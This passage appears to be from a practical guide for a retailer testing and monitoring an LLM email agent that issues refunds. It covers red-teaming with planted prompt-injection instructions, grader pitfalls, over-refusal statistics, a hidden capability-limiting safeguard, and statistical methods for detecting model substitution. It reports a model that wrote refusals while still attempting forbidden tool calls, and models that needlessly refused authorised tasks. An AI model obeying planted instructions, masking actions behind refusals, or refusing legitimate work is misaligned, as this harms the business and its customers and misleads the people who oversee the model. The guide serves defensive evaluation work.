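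Published tests have the same problem. Anthropic's new election test for Opus 5 has 120 conversations, made by running twelve scenarios ten times with different personas and lengths. It therefore reveals more about those twelve scenarios than about election conversations in general. Cartagena and Teixeira ran every configuration three times, and they acknowledge that treating the runs as independent understated their margins of error. When they kept only one run per configuration, 13 of their 16 significant differences remained significant. Gupta, Saha and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling whole groups of related prompts, a method the retailer could copy.

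Repeated runs are still useful because a single run can misrepresent a scenario. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports testing a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (a setting that controls how varied the replies are). For 32% of the prompts, the verdict changed at least once. A sensible plan is to spend most of the budget on different scenarios, run each one a few times, and then run those that failed or gave mixed results many more times.

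When comparing two versions, the retailer should use the same scenarios for both. Some emails are harder than others, and using the same ones largely cancels out this difference, so the retailer usually needs fewer trials. For larger studies, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) at NIST, the US standards agency, describe statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty separately.

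The cost of running the model is rarely the obstacle. Cartagena and Teixeira paid about $120 for roughly 17,500 runs across six models, though tests with long email threads would cost more. Most of the budget will go to paying people to write distinct scenarios and check the grades.

### Checking the grader

The retailer will have thousands of results to judge, so it will want a program to judge them. To check for refunds, the program can simply search the test payment records. Checking wording, such as whether the reply described the returns policy correctly, is usually done with another language model. IMDA recommends that people check a sample of that model's judgements.

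A grader that reads only an agent's reply can badly misjudge what the agent did. In the runs where Cartagena and Teixeira urged models to use their tools, GPT-5.2 wrote a refusal 266 times, but in 211 of those cases it also attempted a forbidden tool call. A grader looking for phrases like "I can't help with that" would have passed all 266.

Agreement between automatic judges varies a lot. Cao and colleagues' two judges agreed on whether the model had complied in 98.7% of answers. In *The Instability of Safety*, a different pair agreed only moderately, scoring 0.62 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing one judge with the other lowered the share of unstable prompts from 32% to 27.3%. Even judges that agree closely can be inaccurate, since both may make the same mistake.

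Human labels are the better check. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) sorted replies into six types, such as refusal and clarification. One person checked 105 of the final automatic labels and agreed with 72. Most of the disagreements involved "safe help", where a model gives limited assistance instead of refusing. The retailer can avoid some such disagreements by asking narrower yes-or-no questions, such as "Did the reply promise a refund?"

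Two employees should label a sample independently, without seeing the program's verdicts, and settle their disagreements before comparing their labels with the program's. The sample should include every failure the program reported and a random selection of the passes, which may include failures it missed. Suppose the program reports failures in 1% of 1,000 replies, and employees check 100 of the passes and find no mistakes. Up to about 3% of the passes could still be failures, so the true failure rate could be near 4%. If the retailer needs more certainty, it has to check more passes.

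### Counting wrongful refusals

In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and Huang (2026) measured both harmful actions and needless refusals. They varied whether each workflow looked risky or routine and whether it was authorised. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the unauthorised actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks that looked risky. In the email agent, the same pattern would prevent almost all fraudulent refunds but leave many legitimate requests from customers with recalled products uncompleted.

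Some of the apparent differences between models come from how often they use tools at all. Under the neutral prompt in Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no tool call in 74% of runs, and DeepSeek V3.2 in only 7%. In the runs where models did use a tool, all six avoided forbidden calls at similarly low rates, between 11% and 24%. Declining to act was often the right response in these tests because the requests were improper. Only legitimate requests can show whether a model avoids its tools when it should use them. Cartagena and Teixeira included some, but mainly to check that their rules did not flag permitted actions.

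Gupta and Tanwisuth studied whether system prompts help a model tell safe requests from unsafe ones or just make it refuse more. They tested 13 models with eight kinds of safety instruction and measured the two effects separately. The first measure, called discriminability, is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, F is the share of safe requests it refuses, and z converts each share to a position on a bell curve. A model that refuses more of everything can keep the same d′. The second measure, the criterion, records how readily the model refuses overall.

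More detailed instructions made models more likely to refuse requests but did not reliably change how well they distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones. At the average values Gupta and Tanwisuth report, replacing a vague instruction with a detailed one that includes a default for uncertain cases would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 75% to 80%, and refusals of safe requests from about 4.6% to 5.8%. The evidence is stronger for the ten open-weight models, because the three most advanced models in the study received only 28 to 30 requests each.

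If the retailer adds "refuse when in doubt" to its system prompt, it should therefore expect some of the safety improvement to come from refusing honest customers. To compare prompts fairly, it needs to report how often the assistant refuses legitimate requests and how often it grants requests it should refuse. It also needs to decide how many wrong refusals it would accept to prevent one harmful response. Preventing the disclosure of a home address would justify many more than preventing an undeserved £20 refund.

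### Public tools and test sets

The retailer can use one of several free tools to run scenarios and store results instead of writing its own testing software, but it will need to add its refund rules.

| Tool or test set | What it provides | Use for the email agent | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute | Open-source software for running tests, including tests of agents with tools | Running the retailer's own scenarios repeatedly and keeping full records | The retailer must supply the scenarios and grading rules |
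| Petri, from Anthropic | Open-source software in which one model plays the user and simulates tools, and another scores the conversation | Exploring long arguments with customers | Both the tester and the grader are language models |
| HELM Safety, from Stanford | A public comparison of models on several existing safety tests | Checking the bare model | Fixed questions, some of them too easy for current models |
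| AILuminate, from MLCommons | Prompts about hazards such as violent crime and self-harm | Checking replies to dangerous requests | Little connection to refunds or customer records |
| Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation | Open-source software that includes AILuminate and other public tests | An alternative to Inspect with ready-made tests | General tests need adapting |
| BIPIA, from Microsoft | Examples of instructions hidden in outside material | Ideas for planted instructions | A fixed and fairly old collection |

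Researchers call a test set saturated when most models score at or near the top. Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* page marks one of the HELM Safety sets as saturated. The set's 995 items come from conversations in which people attacked older Anthropic models, and HELM replays those attacks to newer models. The attackers were responding to the older models' replies, so the replayed attacks may miss a newer model's weaknesses. Anthropic reports that Claude models have also saturated most public tests of prompt injection.

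A saturated test is still useful for detecting faults. If the bare model scores 99% and the finished application scores 90%, something in the prompt, the fine-tuning or the test software has gone wrong. But it would be a mistake to report the 99% to management as evidence that the email agent is secure.

Even a fresh set of fixed attacks understates what a persistent attacker can do. Anthropic warns that fixed collections can give "a false sense of security", because a model may resist known attacks but fail against new ones. IMDA describes how the testing company Prism Eval tested the customer-service chatbot at Singapore's Changi Airport with a program that rewrote its prompts according to the chatbot's previous replies. The retailer could use similar software or give a few inventive employees two days each to get an undeserved refund from the test system. It should record every attempt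 so that it can report the success rate after one, ten or a hundred tries, as well as the average per email. It can then add each successful attack to the fixed set to check that old faults have not returned.

### Getting permission

Most of these tests need no special permission. The retailer can send ordinary complaints, borderline refund requests and questions about its returns policy as often as its contract and usage limits allow. Attacks are different because the provider may mistake them for real abuse when monitoring the account, and suspend the account that the retailer's live agent depends on.

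Providers have generally prohibited customers from getting around safeguards without approval. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy barred deliberately bypassing its guardrails to obtain harmful output, including by prompt injection, without prior authorisation. OpenAI's January 2025 policy made an exception for red teaming that the company supported. Google's December 2024 policy on generative AI prohibited circumventing safety filters. Providers revise these policies, so the retailer should read the version in force on the day it tests.

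It is unclear whether such wording covers a company that hides a refund instruction in an invented email to its own test agent. Nobody receives harmful material and no real money moves, but the method is still prompt injection. The safest course is for the retailer to ask the provider's sales or support contact in writing, and to start only once the provider agrees. A good request includes the account and model, the dates, the approximate number of attempts and the kinds of behaviour under test. The retailer should also explain that the customers and payments are invented, and ask whether the provider wants to hear about successful attacks.

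A provider's bug bounty permits attacks within published limits, but usually only on the provider's own products, so a retailer cannot assume the bounty covers its own agent. If the model runs on a cloud host or inside a vendor's product, that company's terms also apply, and the retailer needs its agreement before attacking systems shared with other customers.

A separate test account makes the retailer's traffic easier for the provider to recognise, but a suspension could still extend to the whole company, so the retailer should ask about that too. It has little reason to request instructions for weapons or malicious software, because specialists have already run those tests and they are the most likely to lead to suspension. It would do better to test whether its application grants fraudulent refunds or discloses addresses.

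## Checking that the model served is the model that was tested

The retailer's own tests, like the provider's system card, cover one model in one configuration. The results apply to live email only if the same model answers customers with the same settings and safeguards. The retailer sees only a model name and the model's replies, and the model, settings or safeguards can change while the name stays the same.

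### What can change behind a name

Some model names are aliases that point to whichever version is newest. According to Anthropic's documentation, the alias "opus" in Claude Code means the newest Opus model on Anthropic's own API but an earlier one on some other hosts. Two teams in one company could therefore use the same alias and get different models.

A provider may also route some requests to another model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors send suspicious traffic for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. At first, OpenAI did not notify some users of the switch. A message in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, on OpenAI's forum, describes such notices as still planned. By April 2026, the switch appeared in a notice and the response's model field, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a personal blog post. On the API, OpenAI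 may instead temporarily suspend access to a model and return an error.

Anthropic handles flagged requests to Claude Fable 5 differently in its apps and on its API. In the apps, it passes the request to an Opus model and tells the user. On the API, it blocks the request by default and returns the category of the reason. A developer can write its own retry or opt in to automatic fallback to another model, and Anthropic records any automatic fallback in the response. If the retailer does neither, a customer whose email triggers a classifier gets no answer.

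How often requests fall back depends on the task. By Anthropic's average, Fable 5 fell back in under 5% of sessions, but in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, 20.9% of trials fell back. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on that test, and Mythos 5, which has the same weights, scored 88.0%.

Companies between the provider and the deployer can change settings too. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many hosts, ignored one way of setting the reasoning effort of recent Claude models until June 22, 2026. When it began applying that setting, a customer who had chosen low effort months earlier could have seen different answers without having changed anything.

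Hosts of open-weight models can also compress them through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. This makes the model cheaper to run and slightly changes its answers. A host may do this without telling customers.

### Serving faults and bad updates in 2025

A provider that intends to serve the right model can still fail to do so. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's published account of infrastructure faults that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. Some routing errors sent requests to misconfigured servers. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A customer with a few hundred emails a day and no access to the provider's logs would have struggled to detect them sooner.

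Changes to a system prompt can also have large effects. In three incidents in 2025, someone deployed a modified system prompt for the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

In OpenAI's best-known case, an update meant to improve GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model flatter users excessively. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days. It had tested the update before release, but had no test specifically for flattery. A fixed snapshot would have protected a deployer from that update, but not from a routing fault like Anthropic's.

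### What providers and hosts promise

In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that each model ID refers to one fixed snapshot. IDs since the 4.6 generation contain no date, so "claude-opus-5" refers to a fixed snapshot even though it looks like an alias. For some older models, Anthropic's API also accepts aliases, such as "claude-sonnet-4-5", which point to the latest dated snapshot.

Anthropic's promise covers the model's weights and configuration. Anthropic states unusually clearly that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the code that picks the next word) can still change, and that this occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour.

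| Company | Version control | Notice before retirement | What happens at retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every current model ID is a fixed snapshot | A separate schedule for each ID | The customer moves to a new ID |
| OpenAI | Dated names, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialised ones; possibly 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail, though some customers can buy continued access |
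| Amazon Bedrock | The host's own IDs and dates | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others | Requests fail; Amazon does not move customers automatically |
| Microsoft Foundry | The customer picks an upgrade setting | Published schedule; generally available models have an 18-month lifecycle | An automatic upgrade or an error, depending on the setting |

OpenAI makes an exception to its notice periods for safety or compliance. The periods are also not fully dependable. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. That is three months' notice rather than six, and OpenAI's current list of retirements gives no reason.

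A buyer who uses a cloud host should follow the host's retirement dates. AWS's *Model lifecycle* warns that these may differ from the provider's, and that during the notice period a customer may lose access to a model after 15 days without using it. A retailer that keeps an old model as a backup could therefore lose access to it before the official date. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives September 1, 2027 as the earliest retirement date for that model.

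Microsoft lets a customer set a deployment to upgrade to each new default version, upgrade only when its current version expires, or never upgrade. With the third setting, the deployment returns errors after its version expires if nobody has upgraded it. This setting is still the safest for the retailer, because an outage is easier to notice than an untested model issuing refunds. Microsoft forces deployments of preview models to upgrade to the finished version, with at least 30 days' notice.

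### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the system card that it had added a safeguard for requests about building frontier language models, such as those about pretraining pipelines or AI chip design. According to the original wording, quoted by Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the safeguard would "limit Claude's effectiveness" on such requests. Unlike the safeguards for hacking and biology, it did not notify users, who would get a worse answer under the name Fable 5.

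Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other AI developers who might lack adequate protections. Critics mostly objected to the secrecy. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a commentary on the launch, called the visible filters frustrating but legitimate, and the hidden one the damaging part. A customer who paid for Fable 5 and got poor advice on a training pipeline could not tell whether the model could do no better or Anthropic had restricted it.

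Anthropic reversed the decision within two days. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces its apology and its reasons. Anthropic explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It had thought a hidden one could be narrower, ready sooner and less likely to catch innocent requests, but now called this choice "the wrong tradeoff". Under the revised policy, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusal altogether.

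In the revised card of June 11, Anthropic rewrote the description of the safeguard and removed a footnote about the alignment of models running the earlier version. It kept a short account in the model welfare chapter, which says the original safeguard modified the model's capabilities while it ran. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, but Anthropic found no increase in apparent distress with the version it launched. Anyone who downloads the card now gets the new description and needs an older copy or a quotation to read the original.

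The episode also shows the limits of applying one model's test results to another. Anthropic reasoned at launch that Fable 5 would be about as well aligned as Mythos 5, because the underlying model is the same. This reasoning is sound for requests that trigger no safeguard, but weaker when a safeguard alters the model as it runs, because the altered version may behave differently from the one tested.

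If Anthropic had not disclosed the safeguard, a deployer would have had almost no chance of finding it. Affected responses carried the expected model name and did not contain a refusal. Anthropic estimated that about 0.03% of traffic was affected, so a random sample of 200 requests would have had only a 6% chance of including an affected one. Comparing the model with its earlier behaviour would not have helped, because the safeguard was there from the first day. A company that develops AI models would have sent many more of the affected requests and might have noticed weak answers, but it would have needed a copy of the model without the safeguard to prove that they were deliberate.

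The limit did not affect the retailer, because its customers do not ask about pretraining. But a provider could limit answers on another subject in the same way, and the public learned of this limit only because Anthropic documented it.

### Comparing two sets of replies

Statistical tests can detect some undisclosed changes. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask whether two sets of replies come from the same source. The tester picks 20 to 25 prompts and collects about ten replies to each, both from a trusted copy of the model and from the service under test. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same character, then calculates

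distance = average match within the trusted set + average match within the service's set − 2 × average match between the sets.

If both sets of replies come from the same model, replies match about as well between the sets as within them, and the distance is close to zero. Suppose two replies from the same set agree at 20 positions on average, and two from different sets agree at 15. The distance is then 20 + 20 − (2 × 15) = 10. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 1% of the shuffles give a distance of 10 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

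In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed models and models with watermarked output. Detection was less reliable when the tester could see only characters and not tokens, as is usual with an API. Even then, the test caught every swap between models from different families and about three-quarters of swaps between closely related Llama models.

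Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services offering four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. All of Perplexity's services failed. One was as far from Meta's weights as a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. A difference does not necessarily mean worse answers, and the measured distance only partly tracked differences in coding scores. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, but the team states that it shared nothing with any provider before publication.

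The retailer cannot get a trusted copy of Claude or GPT-6. It can save replies today and compare them with next month's to see whether the service has changed, but this would not show whether the service was running the tested model to begin with.

### More sensitive tests

Some APIs return the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens (words or word fragments), which carry much more information than the chosen token alone. In the method of Chauvin and colleagues (2025), the tester sends the single letter "x", requests one token of output with these probabilities, and repeats this about ten times. The tester then averages the logarithm of each token's probability across the requests and compares the averages with those from an earlier set. To judge the difference, the tester randomly shuffles the responses between the two sets many times and checks how often a difference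 at least as large appears.

The team altered small models, some by only a single step of further training, and tested the method on them. It scored 0.915 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Model Equality Testing scored 0.670 on the same changes.

The team also checked 189 commercial services every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 probable changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. It flagged none in OpenAI's 19 services. No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The main obstacle is that only 23% of the services the team could reach through OpenRouter returned probabilities.

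A newer method, from Chauvin and colleagues (2026), needs only text. It looks for "border inputs", short prompts for which two words are almost equally likely to come first in the model's response. At a temperature of zero, a model normally gives the same first word every time, but on a border input it switches between the two. A tiny change in the weights makes one word more likely, and the other stops appearing.

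To find these prompts, the tester sends many candidates three times each and keeps those whose answers vary. The tester then records 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a baseline, and later asks for three more answers to each. If the two words are equally likely, three identical answers to one prompt occur by chance 25% of the time, so a result from a single prompt is weak evidence. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about 0.1%.

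Over 23 days, the team found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them. The company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Requests using the old name still worked, but customers who read the changelog would have known about the change.

Border inputs are hard to use on the newest Claude models. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* states that the temperature must be 1.0 or unset and that thinking is always on. At that temperature, the first word can vary even when the model has not changed. The method also fails if the service hides the start of the model's reasoning.

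### Finding an occasional substitute

A dishonest host could send only some requests to a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes this kind of random mixing as a way to defeat an audit. An accidental fault can look similar, as when some requests to Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this case. The tester sends 200 different prompts to the service, then uses the claimed model's weights to calculate how surprising each reply is:

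z = (surprise of the reply − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

The surprise of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives it, and the tester adds up the surprises over the reply. An honest host's settings, such as a different temperature, tend to shift all the scores together, so the tester first finds the temperature that best centres them on zero. With a substitute model, a few replies still score very high. The tester counts the replies that score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest service would produce.

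On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a different model wrote 10% of the replies, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. The worst result was for an older Qwen model, where the method never detected 10% substitution under one set of conditions, even with 400 requests. Model Equality Testing, adapted to the same false-alarm rules, detected none of the 10% mixtures with 200 requests. This comparison comes from the new method's developers, but it fits how the older test works, since that test averages over all replies and so hides a few odd ones.

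*DiFR* (2025) uses a stricter method. The host and the tester use the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, so the tester can check individual words against a trusted copy of the model instead of comparing overall patterns.

| Method | What the tester needs | Reported cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text, and a trusted copy or saved replies | Under $1 per audit | Slight changes and occasional substitutes |
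| Probability tracking | Word probabilities from the API | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | Changes that leave the first word alone |
| Border inputs | Text at very low temperature | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | Changes in models with a fixed temperature or hidden reasoning |
| API-TAIL | Text, the model's weights and a graphics chip | Under $0.16, plus 2 to 8 minutes of computing | Some closely related substitutes; unusable on closed models |

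For a retailer using a recent Claude model, the first method with saved replies is the only practical choice in the table. The better tests mostly help buyers of open-weight models. Those buyers also have more reason to worry, because many hosts compete on price to serve those models.

### Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs

A provider could use hardware attestation to prove which model it ran. A special chip computes a hash of the software and weights loaded on the machine. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes. The chip signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The customer then checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved model. The customer doesn't have to rely on the host's claim about which model ran, but still has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the machine.

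Nvidia has sold data-centre chips with such features since its H100 generation, and some cloud hosts rent machines that use them, so a buyer with its own engineers can already run an open-weight model this way. For a closed model, the provider would have to publish the hash and let customers request the signed result. Anthropic's versioning policy contains a written promise of fixed weights but no signed measurement that a customer could check.

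Cryptographic proofs do not need a trusted chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of sealed fingerprint of the weights. With each reply, it sends a mathematical proof that those weights produced the reply from that input, without revealing the weights. These proofs take a lot of computing. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one answer from an image classifier with 68 million parameters. By 2024, a system called zkLLM needed several minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters, nearly 200 times as many, according to Chauvin and colleagues. This is rapid progress, but still too slow for a customer-service agent. A scheme called TOPLOC needs less computing because it checks compact fingerprints of the model's computation, but it also requires the provider's cooperation.

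Neither technique shows that a model is safe. Perfect proof that Opus 4.8 answered every email would not lower the rate at which it follows planted instructions. A model with a backdoor would also pass the check, because the backdoor is part of the approved weights. The proof also covers only what the provider includes in it. If a safeguard rewrote the prompt before it reached the model, a proof covering only the weights would still be valid.

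### A monitoring routine for the retailer

The easiest check is to record what the API already returns. For every email, the retailer should log the requested model, the model named in the response, any refusal reason and any fallback. An unexpected model name or a sudden rise in refusals should trigger an alert immediately. A program can also check retirement dates every week, since OpenAI publishes them in a machine-readable field. A retailer that bought a finished product needs its vendor to keep these logs.

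The second check runs a fixed set of 50 invented emails through the whole application every week, four times each. Most should be ordinary complaints and refund requests with a clear right answer. A few should be close to what the provider's safeguards detect, such as an email asking whether two cleaning products are safe to mix, which might trigger a chemistry classifier. At the price Cartagena and Teixeira paid for their tests, the 200 runs would cost about $1.40 a week.

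Suppose the agent normally gets 2% of these runs wrong, or four a week. An alarm set at ten or more errors in a week would go off by chance about once every two and a half years. If the error rate rose to 5%, the alarm would have a 55% chance of going off in any one week and 96% within four weeks. Repeated runs of the same email are acceptable here because the retailer wants to know whether the results for this set have changed, not how the agent would handle all possible mail.

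The routine might catch a fault like the one in Sonnet 4. If 16% of requests went to a bad server that got 20% of them wrong, the overall error rate would be about 5%. The routine would probably miss a fault that affected 1% of requests.

For the third check, the retailer sends 25 short prompts to the bare model each month and uses Model Equality Testing to compare the new replies with saved ones. This can reveal changes that have not yet caused errors. If the bare model's replies are stable but the application's results get worse, the retailer should look first at its own prompt, filters and tools.

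If either test raises an alarm, the retailer should repeat that test the next day, because a real change, unlike a chance result, will usually persist. If the alarm returns, staff should check what they changed that week, read the provider's and host's changelogs, and send the provider a few examples with dates and request numbers. Until they have an explanation, they should rerun the full refund tests and have a person approve refunds.

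## Handling what cannot be verified: contract, design and decision

Even after testing and monitoring, the retailer still has to take some claims on trust. For example, it may not know whether Anthropic's probes for planted instructions screen its API traffic, or how the model would respond to a kind of attack that nobody has tried yet. For each such claim, it can get a promise from the provider, design the application so that it loses little if the claim is false, or not use the model for the task that depends on the claim.

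### Whether a system card is part of the contract

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* list the documents that make up the agreement, including the usage policy, the data processing addendum and the pricing page. The list does not include system cards, and the agreement replaces "all other understandings" about the services. A retailer that chose Opus 5 because of the 2.0% attack success rate in the model's system card would therefore probably have no claim for breach of contract if 20% of attacks on its own agent succeeded.

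The definition of "Services" includes related documentation, which might cover a system card. This would hardly help the retailer, because Anthropic provides the services "as is", with no warranty that they are accurate, complete or error-free. Some software contracts warrant that a product will match its documentation. A buyer whose contract includes such a warranty should ask the provider to confirm in writing that "documentation" includes the system card.

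A provider that knowingly published false figures could still face a misrepresentation claim in many legal systems, whatever its contract says. But the retailer would have to show that the figures were false, and it usually cannot see the records that would prove it. The retailer does better to ask the provider to state the one or two facts it relies on most in a signed amendment, which Anthropic's terms allow.

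A provider is unlikely to promise that attacks will succeed less than 2% of the time, because it does not control the attackers or the retailer's system prompt. It could more easily promise that its probes screen the retailer's traffic and that it will give 30 days' notice before removing them. Someone at the provider would then have to check that the probes do screen that traffic before signing, although the promise does not prove that they work.

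### What the published terms give a buyer

Anthropic and OpenAI publish terms that apply to customers who have not negotiated their own. A retailer that gets a model through Amazon or Microsoft needs to compare the host's terms as well.

| What to ask for | What the published terms and policies offer | What the retailer can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes to the model or its safeguards | Anthropic: no such duty in the commercial terms. OpenAI: an email if an update materially reduces functionality | Test a fixed set of emails every week |
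| Access to the tested version | Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft: published retirement dates | Keep a tested substitute |
| Notice of incidents | Anthropic: reasonable efforts to give notice of a suspension | Watch the provider's status page and changelog |
| Permission to attack its own application | Anthropic: prior authorisation for bypassing safeguards. OpenAI: an exception for red teaming it supports | Get written consent before each round of tests |
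| Audit rights | Anthropic: none in the commercial terms | Read auditors' reports and outside evaluations |
| A warranty of performance | Anthropic: none. OpenAI: none for beta services | Test the application and limit refunds |
| Indemnity, a promise to cover claims by third parties | Anthropic: intellectual property claims only. OpenAI: none for beta services | Limit refunds and consider insurance |

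The promise of an email comes from the 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, so a buyer should check that the current version still contains it. The promise also covers less than a deployer needs, because an update that made the model easier to trick would not necessarily reduce its functionality, and OpenAI could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report.

A retirement schedule also doesn't guarantee access to an old version until the retirement date. Anthropic can end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, even if the model has a year left on its schedule. It can suspend service sooner if it reasonably believes there is a risk to the services, the customer has broken the usage policy, or continuing would materially increase its costs. It accepts no liability for the customer's losses from a suspension.

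Anthropic's indemnity would not cover the retailer's most likely losses, such as an undeserved refund. It covers third-party claims that the retailer's paid use of Claude infringed their intellectual property, but excludes claims that arise from combining Claude with other technology or from the retailer's own inputs. The retailer also has to defend Anthropic against third-party claims related to those inputs, which include customers' emails.

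Anthropic also limits each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and excludes lost profits and other indirect losses. At the price Cartagena and Teixeira paid for their test runs, 50,000 emails a month would cost about $4,100 a year. Even if longer emails raised the cost tenfold, the retailer could recover at most about $41,000, and only after showing a breach. If informal talks failed, it would have to take the dispute to arbitration in San Francisco or, for a European customer, Dublin. The limit does not apply to either side's indemnity, so the retailer's duty to defend Anthropic is uncapped.

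OpenAI's terms are similar in some respects. *OpenAI Business Terms* (ConductAtlas, 2026), which tracks changes to them, recorded in August that they exclude indirect and consequential damages for both sides and make fees non-refundable unless the law or the agreement provides otherwise. OpenAI's *Service Terms* offer beta and preview features "as-is" and exclude them from the company's indemnities. The retailer should therefore check that its chosen model is not a preview before comparing anything else.

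Anthropic's terms also require the customer, here the retailer, to judge whether the model's outputs suit its purpose and whether a person should review them. It must also tell its users not to rely on factual statements in the outputs without checking them. Those users include the retailer's own customers, so it should add such a notice to the agent's emails. The notice may meet Anthropic's terms, but it does little for a customer who sent back a parcel because the agent misstated the returns policy.

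### What large and small buyers can negotiate

Negotiated contracts are usually confidential, so there is little public evidence of what large buyers get. A company that spends millions a year can reasonably ask for a named contact, notice of incidents, a longer notice period and a higher limit on liability. A small retailer will usually have to accept the published terms.

Even banks have trouble with their suppliers, although they can tell them that a regulator expects answers. In November 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, opened an inquiry into the challenges that small banks face with their essential suppliers. In its *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement With Core Service Providers* (2025), the OCC asked how these challenges affect the banks' ability to compete and what it could do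 about them. A shoe shop probably has less leverage than a bank, because it has no such regulator to cite and probably spends less.

The best contract term a small buyer gets is the right to end the agreement. Anthropic's customers can do this at any time by giving notice, without waiting 30 days. This right is useful only if the buyer has another model ready. Small buyers can also send a provider one shared set of questions through a trade association, which takes the provider less work than answering each buyer separately.

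The retailer may not need a separate confidentiality agreement to see an unpublished test result, because Anthropic's standard terms already require each side to protect the other's confidential information. The retailer can cite that clause in its request.

### A refund cap for the email agent

A limit in the payment software works even if the provider's figures are wrong. The retailer can set the limit from its own test results.

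Suppose its tests support a success rate under 1% for planted instructions. If five unrelated people each send one attack a month, the expected number of successes is at most 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, or about one every 20 months. One persistent attacker who tries 200 times could expect up to 200 × 0.01 = 2. The retailer should set the cap with the persistent attacker in mind:

refund cap = acceptable expected loss / (number of attempts × success rate)

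If the retailer can accept an expected loss of $100 from such an attacker, the cap is $100 / (200 × 0.01) = $50. The agent can issue refunds of up to $50 by itself and must pass larger ones to an employee. At this cap, the five random attacks would cost at most $2.50 a month on average.

This calculation assumes that

- real attacks are no better than those in the retailer's test;
- each attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before;
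- a successful attack produces one refund;
- the attacker makes no more than 200 attempts;
- the payment software enforces the cap, so the model cannot override it.

Even if all of this holds, two successes is an average. There is about a 5% chance of five or more, which would cost at least $250.

Some of the assumptions are also likely to fail. The hidden line in the late-parcel email asked for five refunds, not one. An attacker who finds an email that works will send it again. On average, the attacker makes about 87 attempts before succeeding or giving up, which leaves 113. If half of those succeed, in line with Gray Swan's reruns, the expected number of refunds rises from 2 to about 58.

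A second limit on the total paid to any one customer deals with both problems. In the table, this limit is $100 per customer in 30 days, and any request that would exceed it goes to an employee.

| Situation | Expected refunds | Expected loss with only the $50 cap | Loss with the customer limit as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random attacks, 1% success rate | 0.05 | $2.50 | $2.50 on average |
| 200 attempts by one customer, 1% | 2 | $100 | At most $100 |
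| The same, with five refunds per success | 10 | $500 | At most $100 |
| The same, with one refund per success, but reusing an email that works | About 58 | About $2,900 | At most $100 |
| 200 attempts, true rate of 10% | 20 | $1,000 | At most $100 |

The last row matters most for a buyer that cannot verify its provider's claims. If an unannounced change made the model ten times easier to trick, the customer limit would still hold the loss to $100. The retailer can use the test result to choose a sensible limit, but the maximum loss no longer depends on that result.

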